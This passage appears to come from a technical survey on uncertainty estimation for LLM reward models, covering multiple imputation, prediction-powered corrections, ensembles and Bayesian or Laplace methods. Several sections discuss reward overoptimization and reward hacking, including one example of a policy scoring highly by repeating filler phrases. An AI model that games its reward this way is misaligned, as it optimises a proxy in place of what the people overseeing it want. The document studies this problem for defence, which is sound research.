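Ranking websites often use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, show how to use a judge when comparisons are chosen this way. They divide each human vote's contribution by the probability that the website would choose that pair of models at that moment, so a vote on a pair that had a 10% chance counts ten times. They also learn a separate λ for each pair, and this λ shrinks towards zero where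 the judge is uninformative.

Their method needs fewer costly comparisons, and in simulations it cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. But they prove that some random sampling must continue as long as the judge is imperfect. If the website stopped showing certain pairs to people, it could no longer measure the judge's error on them.

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider a budget that can buy two kinds of human judgment. Two AI models guess each item's true value, and a person can either say which guess is closer or, at a higher cost, supply the true value. The method chooses the kind of judgment for each item using only information already on record, so the labels are missing at random by design. The cheaper comparisons can be worth buying, but if the share of true values becomes negligible, the estimate no longer approaches the truth as data accumulate.

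None of these designs helps if annotators skip questions for reasons related to their preferences. In the earlier example, where 69% of respondents but only 60% of all people prefer the first answer, a prediction-powered correction would move the judge's labels towards 69%. Developers have to follow up on skipped comparisons or let annotators record that they are undecided.

### How the corrections compare with multiple imputation

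Multiple imputation can also correct a biased judge if the imputer uses the human labels to estimate how often people agree with each verdict. In the table of 1,000 shared pairs, people chose the first answer in 85% of the pairs where the judge picked it and in 10% of the others. The judge picked the first answer in 81% of the 9,000 unlabelled pairs, so these rates imply that people would choose it in 70.75% of them. Including the human labels gives an estimate of 70.7%, the same as the prediction-powered estimate with the best λ. The standard errors also agree closely if the imputer redraws both rates for each label set.

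The methods give different results when the judge's errors vary in ways the imputer doesn't model. If the judge favours long answers only on coding prompts, and the imputer uses one pair of error rates for every topic, every label set will be wrong about coding in the same way. A prediction-powered loss remains unbiased for coding because it compares human and judge labels on the coding pairs, though it may be noisy if few of those pairs have human labels.

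| | Multiple imputation | Prediction-powered training | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which human labels it needs | missing at random, given what the imputer uses | chosen at random or with known probabilities | chosen at random |
| What it assumes about the judge | the imputer models its errors correctly | nothing | nothing, but part of its bias may remain |
| What it delivers | several reward models and a variance for each margin | one reward model trained on unbiased gradients | one reward model trained on gradients with less total error |

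Prediction-powered inference provides confidence intervals for simple quantities such as a win rate or a regression coefficient. For a large reward model, however, the corrected loss produces a single set of rewards without standard errors. To measure uncertainty as well, developers could resample the human-labelled pairs, repeat the corrected training on each resample and compare the margins.

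## Training an ensemble of reward models

Training a separate reward model on each resampled set of labels produces an ensemble. Machine-learning researchers treat disagreement between an ensemble's members as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but the quality of that measure depends on what differs between the members. If they all train on the same imputed labels, they can agree closely and still be wrong.

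### How disagreement becomes an estimate

For each comparison, the developers average the members' margins to get an estimate and use the standard deviation as its uncertainty. For example, five members with margins of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 give an estimate of 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The reasoning is that separate training runs should agree where the labels settle a question and differ where they don't.

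This works only for errors that differ from member to member. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and there are J members, then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected variance between members = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The second formula omits the shared part. Training more members reduces Var(u)/J but does not change Var(c), and the disagreement can't be used to estimate Var(c).

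Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the members' scores can reveal the shared part. Suppose five members train on the rounded labels of the running example and all give a margin near 3.48. The members are right if 97% of people prefer the worked example, but every member is too high by 2.63 if only 70% do. The rewards are identical in both cases, so the developers need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human labels, to know which is true.

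### What can differ between members

The easiest thing to vary between ensemble members is the random seed, which sets the starting values of new layers and the order of the training data. In the running example, the loss has a single lowest point, so every seed leads to the same margin. The standard deviation across the ensemble is therefore zero, although the true standard error is about 0.07.

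A large network can fit the same labels in many ways, so ensemble members trained from different seeds disagree, but the size of their disagreement is partly arbitrary. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses models that fit a fixed dataset exactly. Where the data don't determine a prediction, the variance between members is proportional to the square of the scale of their starting values, so doubling that scale would quadruple the apparent uncertainty on the same data.

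Ensemble members can also train on resampled data. If the developers resample all 10,000 labels, they treat the imputed ones as people's choices and get a standard deviation of 0.022 for the margin, the same false figure the software reports. With soft labels, the standard deviation is only 0.007, because nine-tenths of the labels are all 0.7 and resampling can't vary them.

The amount of resampling also affects how much the models in an ensemble disagree. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes five reward models, each trained on a random 90% of a preference dataset. Their predicted probabilities had an average standard deviation of only 0.039, partly because estimates that each leave out a tenth of the data typically vary a third as much as bootstrap estimates do.

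| What differs between members | What their disagreement reveals | What they still share | Standard deviation in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | chance in training, and questions the labels leave open | base model, all labels | 0 |
| Output head or adapter | the same, within one mostly fixed network | most of the network, all labels | 0 |
| Resampled data, same imputed labels | the limited number of labels, as if all were human | base model, the imputer's guesses | 0.022 |
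| Pretraining run | how far the answer depends on what the base model happened to learn | all labels | not modelled |
| Imputed label set, imputer refitted | uncertainty about the missing labels | base model, any consistent bias of the imputer | 0.065 |

Only the method in the last row changes the guessed labels. In the worked example of multiple imputation, one label set led to a margin of about 0.91 and another to 0.78. Members trained on the first set will all cluster around 0.91, whatever their seed, output head or pretraining, so their disagreement won't reflect the 0.78 from the other set.

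When an ensemble of reward models imputes the preference labels, information about its disagreement can be lost. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from Cohere, describes a reward model whose first training stage used about 4 million samples relabelled by such an ensemble. The targets were soft labels, so disagreement within the ensemble could at most move a label closer to 50%, where it looks the same as disagreement between people. Training a new ensemble on those labels would not recover the lost information.

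### Several label sets, two seeds on each

The developers can measure both kinds of variation by training more than one model on each label set.

1. They make m label sets, refitting the imputer each time.
2. On each set, they train S reward models that differ only in their random seed.
3. For each comparison of interest, they compute the margin that every model gives.
4. They split the variance of these margins into a part between seeds and a part between label sets.

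The split needs two formulas:

V_seeds = average, over the label sets, of the variance between seeds,

V_labels = variance of the label-set averages − V_seeds/S.

The second formula includes a subtraction because each label-set average still contains some seed noise. Without the subtraction, the developers would attribute to the labels variation that comes from training. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

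Suppose the reward model is now a large network, and the developers train it on three label sets with two seeds each. The margins in this example are invented.

| Label set | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average | Variance between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.0002 |

The overall average is 0.85. V_seeds is 0.0009, a standard deviation of 0.03. The three averages have a variance of 0.0049, and subtracting half of V_seeds gives a V_labels of 0.0045, a standard deviation of 0.07. If the developers had trained all six models on label set 3, they would have reported a margin of about 0.92 with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

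The two parts enter the total variance differently. Averaging over more seeds removes seed noise, so for the pooled margin it shrinks with the number of models. Averaging over more label sets doesn't remove V_labels, because the sets differ only to the extent that the human labels leave the answer uncertain. With the within-imputation variance W from Rubin's rules, the total is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) V_labels + V_seeds/(mS).

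This gives a standard error of 0.081. Dividing V_seeds by the number of models would understate the uncertainty for comparisons unlike anything in the training data. Models trained with different seeds may score these comparisons differently because no label constrains the scores, and averaging the scores doesn't make up for the missing labels. Using the full V_seeds raises the standard error to about 0.09.

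Three label sets are enough to show the arithmetic but too few for a useful estimate. If the averages are normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from three of them is compatible with a true value between 0.5 and 6 times as large. With 20 sets, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.5 times. Training extra models on new label sets therefore improves the estimate more than adding seeds per set. Two seeds per set are enough, because the developers average the seed variance over all the sets.

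V_labels includes random variation from training the imputer, because each set of labels comes from a newly trained imputer. Neither part includes a bias that all the imputers share.

### Centring the rewards

The arbitrary constant in each member's rewards cancels in the margins, but it can hide how closely members agree when their single rewards are compared. If one member's rewards for a prompt are all 100 higher than another's, the two members agree on every margin, but their rewards for each answer have a standard deviation of 71.

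The problem also affects rules that pick out one member's reward. If the developers use the lowest reward in the ensemble, they will always get the member with the low constant, and the other member might as well not exist. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small penalty to the training loss,

η (r₁ + r₂)²,

which pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* includes the same kind of penalty and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

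If the rewards in a pair sum exactly to zero, each is half the margin in size, so its standard deviation is half the margin's and the two aren't directly comparable. The penalty also acts only on training pairs, so the constants may drift apart again on new prompts. Working with margins avoids both problems.

### Cheaper versions

Twenty label sets with two seeds each require 20 imputers and 40 reward models, which take a lot of storage. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used a reward model built on Gemma-2B, a small language model. It occupied 9.34 gigabytes, so ten separate copies would have needed about 90 gigabytes. The researchers instead froze one copy and trained ten output heads on it, each a single layer that turns the network's internal description of an answer into a reward. The heads had 20,480 trainable parameters in total and added almost nothing to the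 size. Although they were trained on the same data, they disagreed noticeably on benchmark comparisons.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained one shared network together with its three reward heads. They then used the lowest of the three rewards to train a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model, standing in for human preferences, scored this policy about as highly as one trained with three separate reward models.

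Developers could give each head its own label set. If the shared network is frozen, the new labels can change only how each head weighs existing features. If the network trains too, it learns from all the label sets at once, which is close to learning from their average. In both cases, the heads' disagreement does not reflect how different labels would have changed the network's representations. A frozen base may also have been trained on imputed labels, which new label sets for the heads would not vary. *RewardUQ* found that heads on a frozen network did much better when the base was already a reward model, and the bases it used came from Skywork-Reward-V2, which learned mostly from imputed labels.

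Adapters allow more variation. The usual kind, LoRA, adds small trainable matrices to the layers of a frozen network, and each ensemble member can have its own. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that adapters with different random starts gave poor uncertainty estimates, probably because the members were too similar. The paper adds a training term that rewards differences between adapters. This increases disagreement by an amount that depends on the strength of the term, so the disagreement has no fixed relation to how little information the labels contain.

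Disagreement between ensemble members has a clearer meaning when their training data varies. *POETS* (2026) trains ensembles of policies with adapters, and random weights on the training examples were essential for keeping the members different. Diversity also rose as the adapters' rank, which sets their size, increased from 16 to 256. Imputed label sets could replace the random weights, but very small adapters might not be able to fit the differences between the sets.

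### Gleave and Irving: too little variety

The first careful test of ensembles for language reward models, Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), gave a discouraging result. They used human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network. They trained each copy on its own sample of the data, in which every comparison counted either twice or not at all.

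They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label, picking those on which its members disagreed most. With 4,096 labels, this made no significant difference compared with picking at random, although it should train the reward model faster.

To find out why, they needed to know the true preference probabilities. They trained a model on the full human dataset, treated its predictions as the truth and drew labels from them to train the ensemble. They could then check whether the members disagreed more on comparisons where the ensemble's error was larger. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data raised it slightly, but not significantly. The ensemble's average prediction was still well calibrated, but the members' disagreement did not reliably show where it was wrong.

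Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. A correlation measures only whether disagreement is larger where errors are larger, so resampling could still have brought the average disagreement closer to the actual size of the errors without affecting the correlation.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) found a somewhat stronger link between ensemble disagreement and error. It trained five preference models on UltraFeedback comparisons that another model had relabelled. The ensemble's accuracy was 92.0% on the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4% on the tenth with the most. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this link may come from close calls, where models are less accurate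 and their predictions flip more easily.

### Coste and colleagues: ensembles against overoptimization

An ensemble can improve a policy even if its uncertainty estimates are rough. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against those models, and scored the result with the gold model. In one condition they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

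Each ensemble had five members trained on identical labels, including the same flipped ones. Only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data differed. The experiment compared three ways of combining the rewards:

- the mean of the five rewards;
- the lowest of the five (worst-case optimization);
- the mean minus λ times the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization).

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later derived all three from a single formula.

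For best-of-n selection, the policy generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by 70% to 75% when a quarter of the labels were flipped. Using the lowest reward or the variance penalty prevented overoptimization in both conditions. The plain mean did not prevent it with flipped labels, because one member that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average.

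The effect was smaller with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose at the time. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss in quality. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 20 times larger, and the policy ended up noticeably worse.

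Flipped labels also made the members disagree much more from the start. During PPO training on the mean reward, their variance grew about 2.5-fold as the policy moved towards answers on which they disagreed. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Noisy labels therefore increase the variance between seeds, since each network fits the noise differently. But this variance doesn't measure how the rewards would have changed if different labels had been flipped.

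### Eisenstein and colleagues: errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The design is nested like the one above, but with pretraining runs in place of label sets. Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preference labels.

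The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons like those in training. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same run tended to overrate each other's picks.

Ensembles of five reward models worked better when each member came from a separate pretraining run. In best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger reward model scored the summary these ensembles chose above the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single model. The larger model had trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some errors with the ensembles. Evaluation by a separate language model showed more overoptimization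 than evaluation by the larger reward model. Unlike in Coste and colleagues' results, the rule for combining rewards made little difference, and the plain mean was usually among the best.

Different pretraining didn't prevent errors that came from the preference data. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, the policy used lists in roughly half of its answers. Summaries doubled in length, although people only slightly preferred longer ones. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so disagreement between members didn't reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that policy training produces answers far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

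*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, a policy trained on its mean reward approaches the policy for the average reward model that the training procedure produces. With n members, the error shrinks like 1/√n. If that average is biased, adding members reduces this error but not the bias.

Recent measurements suggest that ensemble members often share much of their error. In the audit by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another reward model, and noise in that model looks like an error that all members share. In robotics, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared an ensemble whose members share most of one network with an ensemble of separately trained networks. Separate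 training roughly halved the overconfidence of predictions 100 steps ahead, but intervals that should have contained the outcome 68% of the time still did so only 15% of the time.

### Ensembles over imputed label sets

None of these experiments gave ensemble members different labels for the same comparison. Gleave and Irving varied which comparisons each member saw, but not the labels. In their second test, in the main experiment by Coste and colleagues, and in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, the model that supplied the labels also defined the truth, so an ensemble that learned the labeler's mistakes was not counted as wrong. For developers who impute labels, the imputer's mistakes are a large part of what they want to detect.

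If reward models fine-tuned from the same base model are too similar, imputers refitted from the same base probably are as well. Their label sets would then differ less than they should, and V_labels would be too small, especially for kinds of comparison that people rarely labelled. Developers could reduce this problem by using imputers built on several base models. But the shared bias toward lists suggests that this would not remove biases that come from the human labels or that most language models have in common. Developers would still need to correct those biases using human labels from a well-chosen sample.

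It is unclear whether V_labels would be larger than V_seeds in a real reward model. In the running example, V_seeds is zero and the labels account for almost all the variance, but a large network can vary far more with the seed. To find out, developers could take a dataset that people have labelled in full, hide 90% of the labels, make 20 imputed sets and train two seeds on each. They would then train another 40 seeds on a single imputed set, which takes nearly the same compute. Comparing both groups with reward models trained on all the human labels would show which group's disagreement better matches its actual error, both on ordinary comparisons and on answers from a policy trained against the ensemble.

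## Using a Bayesian reward model

A Bayesian reward model estimates uncertainty after a single training run, whereas an ensemble requires training many models. The Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over parameters, called the posterior, which gives more weight to parameters that fit the labels better. Every reward margin then has a distribution too, and its standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty. By default, however, the model treats an imputed label as a person's choice, so the posterior can be far too narrow.

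### The Laplace approximation

The posterior is proportional to the prior, which describes what parameters are plausible before seeing any labels, times the probability of the labels given the parameters. The posterior has no simple formula for a reward model, so developers often approximate it with a normal distribution. *RewardUQ* describes this method, the Laplace approximation, for a linear output head. A frozen language model turns each answer into a list of features z, and the head computes the reward r = θᵀz using weights θ. The prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/κ.

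1. **Find the best fit.** The developers minimize the total Bradley-Terry loss plus (κ/2)‖θ‖², a penalty on large weights that comes from the prior. The minimum is the peak of the posterior.
2. **Compute the curvature at the peak.** It is the matrix

   H = Σ w · ddᵀ + κI.

The sum runs over all training pairs. For each pair, d = z₁ − z₂ is the difference between the answers' features, and w = σ(margin)(1 − σ(margin)) is largest when the two rewards are close. The outer product ddᵀ is the matrix of all pairwise products of d's entries, and I is the identity matrix.
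3. **Compute the standard deviation.** The approximate posterior is a normal distribution centered on the best fit, with covariance H⁻¹. A reward has standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z), and a margin has √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

In the running example, the only feature is whether the answer includes a worked example, so d is 1 and w is 0.21 for every pair. With a weak prior, 1,000 human labels give H = 210 and a standard deviation of 1/√210, or 0.069. This matches the standard error from the human labels.

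With more features, H also depends on which features the labels cover. Suppose the 90% preference for answers that cite a source comes from another 1,000 human labels. Each of these pairs adds 0.09 to H, for a total of 90. If one answer has only a citation and another has only a worked example, the variance of their margin is 1/210 + 1/90, which gives a standard deviation of 0.126. If no training pair differs in some third feature, the weight on that feature keeps its prior standard deviation, which is 1 when κ = 1. The reward is therefore more uncertain for answers unlike those that people compared.

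The margin is again the better quantity to report. *RewardUQ* bounds each reward separately, then compares the upper bound for one answer with the lower bound for the other. If both answers have the untested third feature, each reward has a standard deviation of at least 1. The feature cancels in the margin, so the margin's standard deviation remains 0.126.

### From the output head to adapters

A posterior over the head leaves out uncertainty about the features. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used Laplace-LoRA to extend the posterior to weights deeper in the network. They trained a LoRA adapter as usual, then computed the curvature for its weights.

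The reward is not linear in those weights, so the method replaces it with a straight-line approximation near the best fit:

r(θ) ≈ r(θ̂) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂).

Here θ̂ is the best fit and g is the gradient, which measures how fast the reward changes with each adapter weight. The gradient replaces the features z, so the variance of the reward is gᵀH⁻¹g. For the margin between two answers, the developers use the difference between the answers' gradients in place of g.

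H has a row and a column for every weight, so a million adapter weights would require a trillion entries, and large-scale versions have to approximate it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) computes H exactly, but only for the final layer, which has about 512 parameters and therefore roughly 262,000 entries in H.

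### Why imputed labels shrink the posterior

The counting error from single imputation also occurs here. A pair's label affects the best fit, but given the fitted parameters, the curvature H depends only on which pairs are in the training set. An imputed pair therefore tightens the posterior exactly as much as it would if a human had labelled it.

In the running example, adding the 9,000 soft labels raises H from 210 to 2,100 and again gives the false figure of 0.022. A more accurate approximation to the posterior would not correct this, because the exact posterior is also computed as if 10,000 people had made independent choices.

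The damage can be worse on topics with no human labels. If such a topic has 90 imputed pairs with predicted probabilities close to 50%, then with κ = 1 those pairs cut the standard deviation of the topic's margin from 1 to 0.21. The Bayesian model no longer flags the topic as uncertain, even though the developers have learned nothing about people's preferences on it.

### Curvature from the human pairs only

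The remedy that needs the least computation is to train on all the labels but compute H from only the human-labelled pairs. In the running example, this restores H = 210 and the standard deviation of 0.069, and it takes one pass over 1,000 pairs with no retraining. The standard deviation for the unlabelled topic also returns to its prior value of 1.

The remedy corrects the width of the distribution but not its centre. With rounded labels, the fitted margin is 3.48 and w falls to 0.029. The 1,000 human pairs then give H = 29 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so a 95% interval runs from about 3.1 to 3.8, far above the true 0.85. The remedy also ignores any information that an outside judge's labels add. If the frozen features came from training on imputed labels, H omits the uncertainty about those features.

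### Capping the weight of imputed labels

Developers can also count each imputed pair as a fraction of an observation. If the N imputed pairs share a total weight α, each contributes α/N of its usual loss and curvature. In the running example, H becomes 0.21 × (1,000 + α). Setting α = 0 ignores the imputed labels, and α = 9,000 counts them in full.

Statisticians have long used made-up observations to express prior beliefs. Polson and Sokolov (2026) explain in *Synthetic Priors* that every conjugate prior (one with the same mathematical form as the likelihood) is equivalent to a set of pseudo-data. In a 300-patient trial of an eczema drug, such a prior narrowed their 95% intervals by 3% to 6%, roughly as much as adding 20 to 40 patients would.

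In *Catalytic Priors*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) fit a simple model to the real data, draw synthetic data from it, and use the synthetic data as a prior for a more complex model. They fix the total weight of the synthetic data at α, so drawing more points doesn't add confidence.

By default, they set α to the number of parameters in the complex model. In their study of a job-training programme, the model had 24 parameters and they drew 400 synthetic participants, so each counted as 0.06 of a person. They also suggest choosing the α with the lowest estimated prediction error, or giving α a prior of its own. The default does not suit a large network, which can have far more parameters than there are imputed labels. Each imputed label would then count as more than one person's label.

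A catalytic prior also uses the real data twice, because the simple model learned from them. O'Hagan and Ročková (2025), in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, point this out and take their synthetic data from an AI model trained on other data. They put the prior on the whole distribution of the data, centred on what the AI model generates, with α as the effective number of AI-made observations. To draw from the posterior, they repeat three steps:

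1. Generate a synthetic dataset with the AI model.
2. Draw random weights for all the observations, so that a synthetic observation weighs on average α/m as much as a real one, where m is the number of synthetic observations.
3. Minimize the weighted loss.

Each repetition gives one draw of the parameters, and the distribution of the draws is the posterior. The procedure needs no curvature matrix, but every draw requires a new training run.

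O'Hagan and Ročková choose α in several ways. They can pick the value that best predicts held-out real data. They can make the intervals as wide as those from prediction-powered inference, which corrects the AI's labels against human ones. Or they can resample the real data many times and take the largest α whose 95% intervals still contain a stand-in for the truth at least 95% of the time.

The resampling test can fail badly if the imputed labels were derived from the same human labels that it resamples. In the running example, the test would use the original 70% in place of the true value. If the imputed labels stay at 0.7 in every resample, they pull each estimate towards 70%, and any α passes the test, however large. If the developers instead refit the imputer on each resample, the intervals cover 70% too rarely for any α above zero, so the test correctly gives the imputed labels no weight.

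Labels from an outside judge can merit some weight. The biased judge's 9,000 labels were worth about 53 human labels, so α should be 53, which makes each imputed pair count as about 0.006 of an observation.

### Correcting the labels before weighting them

Giving a judge a smaller weight α reduces the effect of its bias on the estimate but doesn't remove it. *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* (Choi and O'Hagan, 2026) shows that the shift in the estimate is approximately proportional to γ/(1 + γ), where γ = α/n. If n is 1,000 and the judge's share for the first answer is 10 percentage points too high, the estimate shifts by about 0.9 points when α is 100, 5 points when α is 1,000, and 9 points when α is 9,000.

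They therefore correct the AI-made data against human-labelled data before using them as a prior. The correction only has to match the features of the data that determine the estimate, not the whole distribution. For a simple preference rate, that feature is the average label. They recommend fitting the correction to a bootstrap sample of the human labels, so that the posterior includes uncertainty about the correction. This serves the same purpose as refitting an imputer for each label set. In the running example, bootstrapping the correction would raise the standard deviation from 0.022 to about 0.066, even with all 9,000 imputed labels at full weight.

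Some bias remains after the correction. If the correction sample is about as large as the estimation sample, the remaining bias is generally about as large as the posterior's spread, so the resulting intervals can still be somewhat off-centre.

### One posterior for each label set

Multiple imputation fits naturally with a Bayesian reward model. The developers make several label sets, refitting the imputer each time, and compute a Laplace approximation for each set. The combined posterior is an equal mixture of these normal distributions. By the law of total variance, its variance for any margin is

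average of the variances + variance of the means.

These terms are W and B from Rubin's rules, and in the running example they again give a standard deviation of 0.069. With only a few imputed sets, the developers should also add Rubin's B/m term. The Laplace approximation provides W, which is otherwise hard to obtain for a large network.

The developers must average the posteriors, not the labels, to keep the spread between the imputed datasets. O'Hagan and Ročková compare averaging posteriors with averaging the log-likelihood over many synthetic datasets, as a catalytic prior does in the limit. Averaging the log-likelihood produces one typical dataset. For preferences, this amounts to replacing the random draws with soft labels, which removes the spread.

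If the network is frozen, the developers can compute the features once and refit only the head for each label set, which makes using 20 label sets practical. Laplace-LoRA would need 20 adapters and 20 curvature matrices. The table compares the remedies for an imputer trained only on the human labels, so the correct figure is 0.069.

| Treatment of the 9,000 imputed pairs | Standard deviation | Extra work | Main weakness |
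|---|---|---|---|
| Count as human | 0.022 | none | far too confident |
| Leave out of H | 0.069 | one pass over the human pairs | no credit for an informative judge |
| Total weight α = 1,000 | 0.049 | choosing α | too confident unless the labels add information |
| One posterior per label set | 0.069 | refitting the imputer and reward model for each set | depends on a well-specified imputer |

Leaving the imputed pairs out of H is a sensible default when the labels come from self-training. The mixture is worth the extra computation when the imputer combines a judge's verdicts with human labels, because curvature computed only from the human labels would discard the information the judge adds. Neither method detects a bias that all the label sets share.

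### Early experiments with Laplace approximations

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on best-of-n selection in 2024, with a design like that of Coste and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. A 70-million-parameter reward model then chose among up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model scored the chosen answers. In one case of extreme overoptimization during reinforcement learning, the reward model scored an answer at 7.1 and the gold model scored it at −0.9. The answer mostly repeated phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality".

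With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as the number of candidate answers grew. Subtracting a penalty based on the reward's standard deviation or variance gave considerably better results. An ensemble also clearly beat the single model, and adding Laplace-LoRA to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues plotted these results as curves and did not include a table of scores.

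All the labels for the small model were imputed, and the imputer also defined the ground truth. The experiment therefore supports the idea that H can identify answers far from the training pairs, but it can't show whether H reflects uncertainty about the labels.

Their ensemble formula also assumes that the members' errors are independent. It divides the average variance by the number of members and omits the disagreement between them. Five models trained on the same 1,000 human labels, each with a standard deviation of 0.069, would get a combined standard deviation of 0.031, even though together they use no more human labels than one model does.

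Cercola and colleagues used the posterior to decide which pairs to label. Their policy generated several candidate answers to each prompt. They drew rewards from the posterior and took the highest-scoring answer as the first of the pair. They chose the second from the strong candidates, from those with the most uncertain chance of winning, or by a mixture of both criteria. PairRM, a reward model, labeled the pairs in place of human annotators, so these labels were imputed too.

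With 1,400 labels and three runs, the best mixture reached an average accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 56.1% when the policy's answers were paired at random. With 3,500 labels and a single run, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. The larger experiment is only weak evidence for the uncertainty estimate, because the best setting chose rivals for their strength, while choosing the most uncertain rival gave 58.7%. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model has seen more labels.

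### Bayesian reward models in 2026

Recent models often replace the Laplace approximation with variational inference. Developers choose a convenient family of distributions and train its parameters to explain the labels, with a KL penalty for moving away from the prior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from non-negative features and weights, with a prior that pushes many of them towards zero. The features are random to represent ambiguity in the preferences, and the weights are random to represent epistemic uncertainty.

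They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, whose labels they describe as human. The Bayesian model was 74.2% accurate on held-out pairs, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. With 400,000 pairs, the Bayesian model reached 77.0% and the ordinary one 72.1%. The Bayesian model was also more robust to flipped labels, and its rewards depended less on length. On a test where the worse answers are deliberately longer, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

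These gains may come from the sparse weights more than from the posterior, since the tests measured which answer the model preferred, not whether its uncertainty estimates were accurate. The training objective also counts the evidence from all pairs in the same way, so imputed labels would narrow the distribution of the weights, just as they increase H.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, present a model that takes example comparisons as input and outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that one answer beats another. The distribution has a mean and a concentration, which works like a number of observations. They trained the model on Skywork's public preference data without distinguishing human labels from imputed ones. Its accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% with one example comparison to 70.8% with 64.

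The training objective fixes the ideal value of the concentration in advance, so it doesn't count the labels used in training. Hong and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the best concentration for a comparison is 2 + 1/η, where η is the weight on the KL penalty. In the running example, with η = 0.1, the concentration is 12 and the mean is 67%, whether the developers train on 1,000 labels or 10,000. Adding labels, whether imputed or human, therefore doesn't raise this measure of confidence. In the main version of the model, η falls as the number of example comparisons grows, so confidence depends on how many examples the user supplies and not on how many people answered.

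The linear head remains competitive with newer designs. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, it had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings but did worse than an ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. *RewardUQ* also tuned every method on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled. The tuning therefore favoured hyperparameters whose confidence suited GPT-4's labels, and people might have labelled the data differently.

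### Reward models that output a variance

Some reward models output a variance alongside the reward, and it is easy to mistake this for the variance of a posterior. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that people's opinions of an answer follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that the first answer wins is then

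Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s means that people disagree about the answer.

Comparisons alone can't determine s, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. In the running example, a 70% preference fits a difference in means of 0.74 if both standard deviations are 1, and a difference of 7.4 if both are 10.

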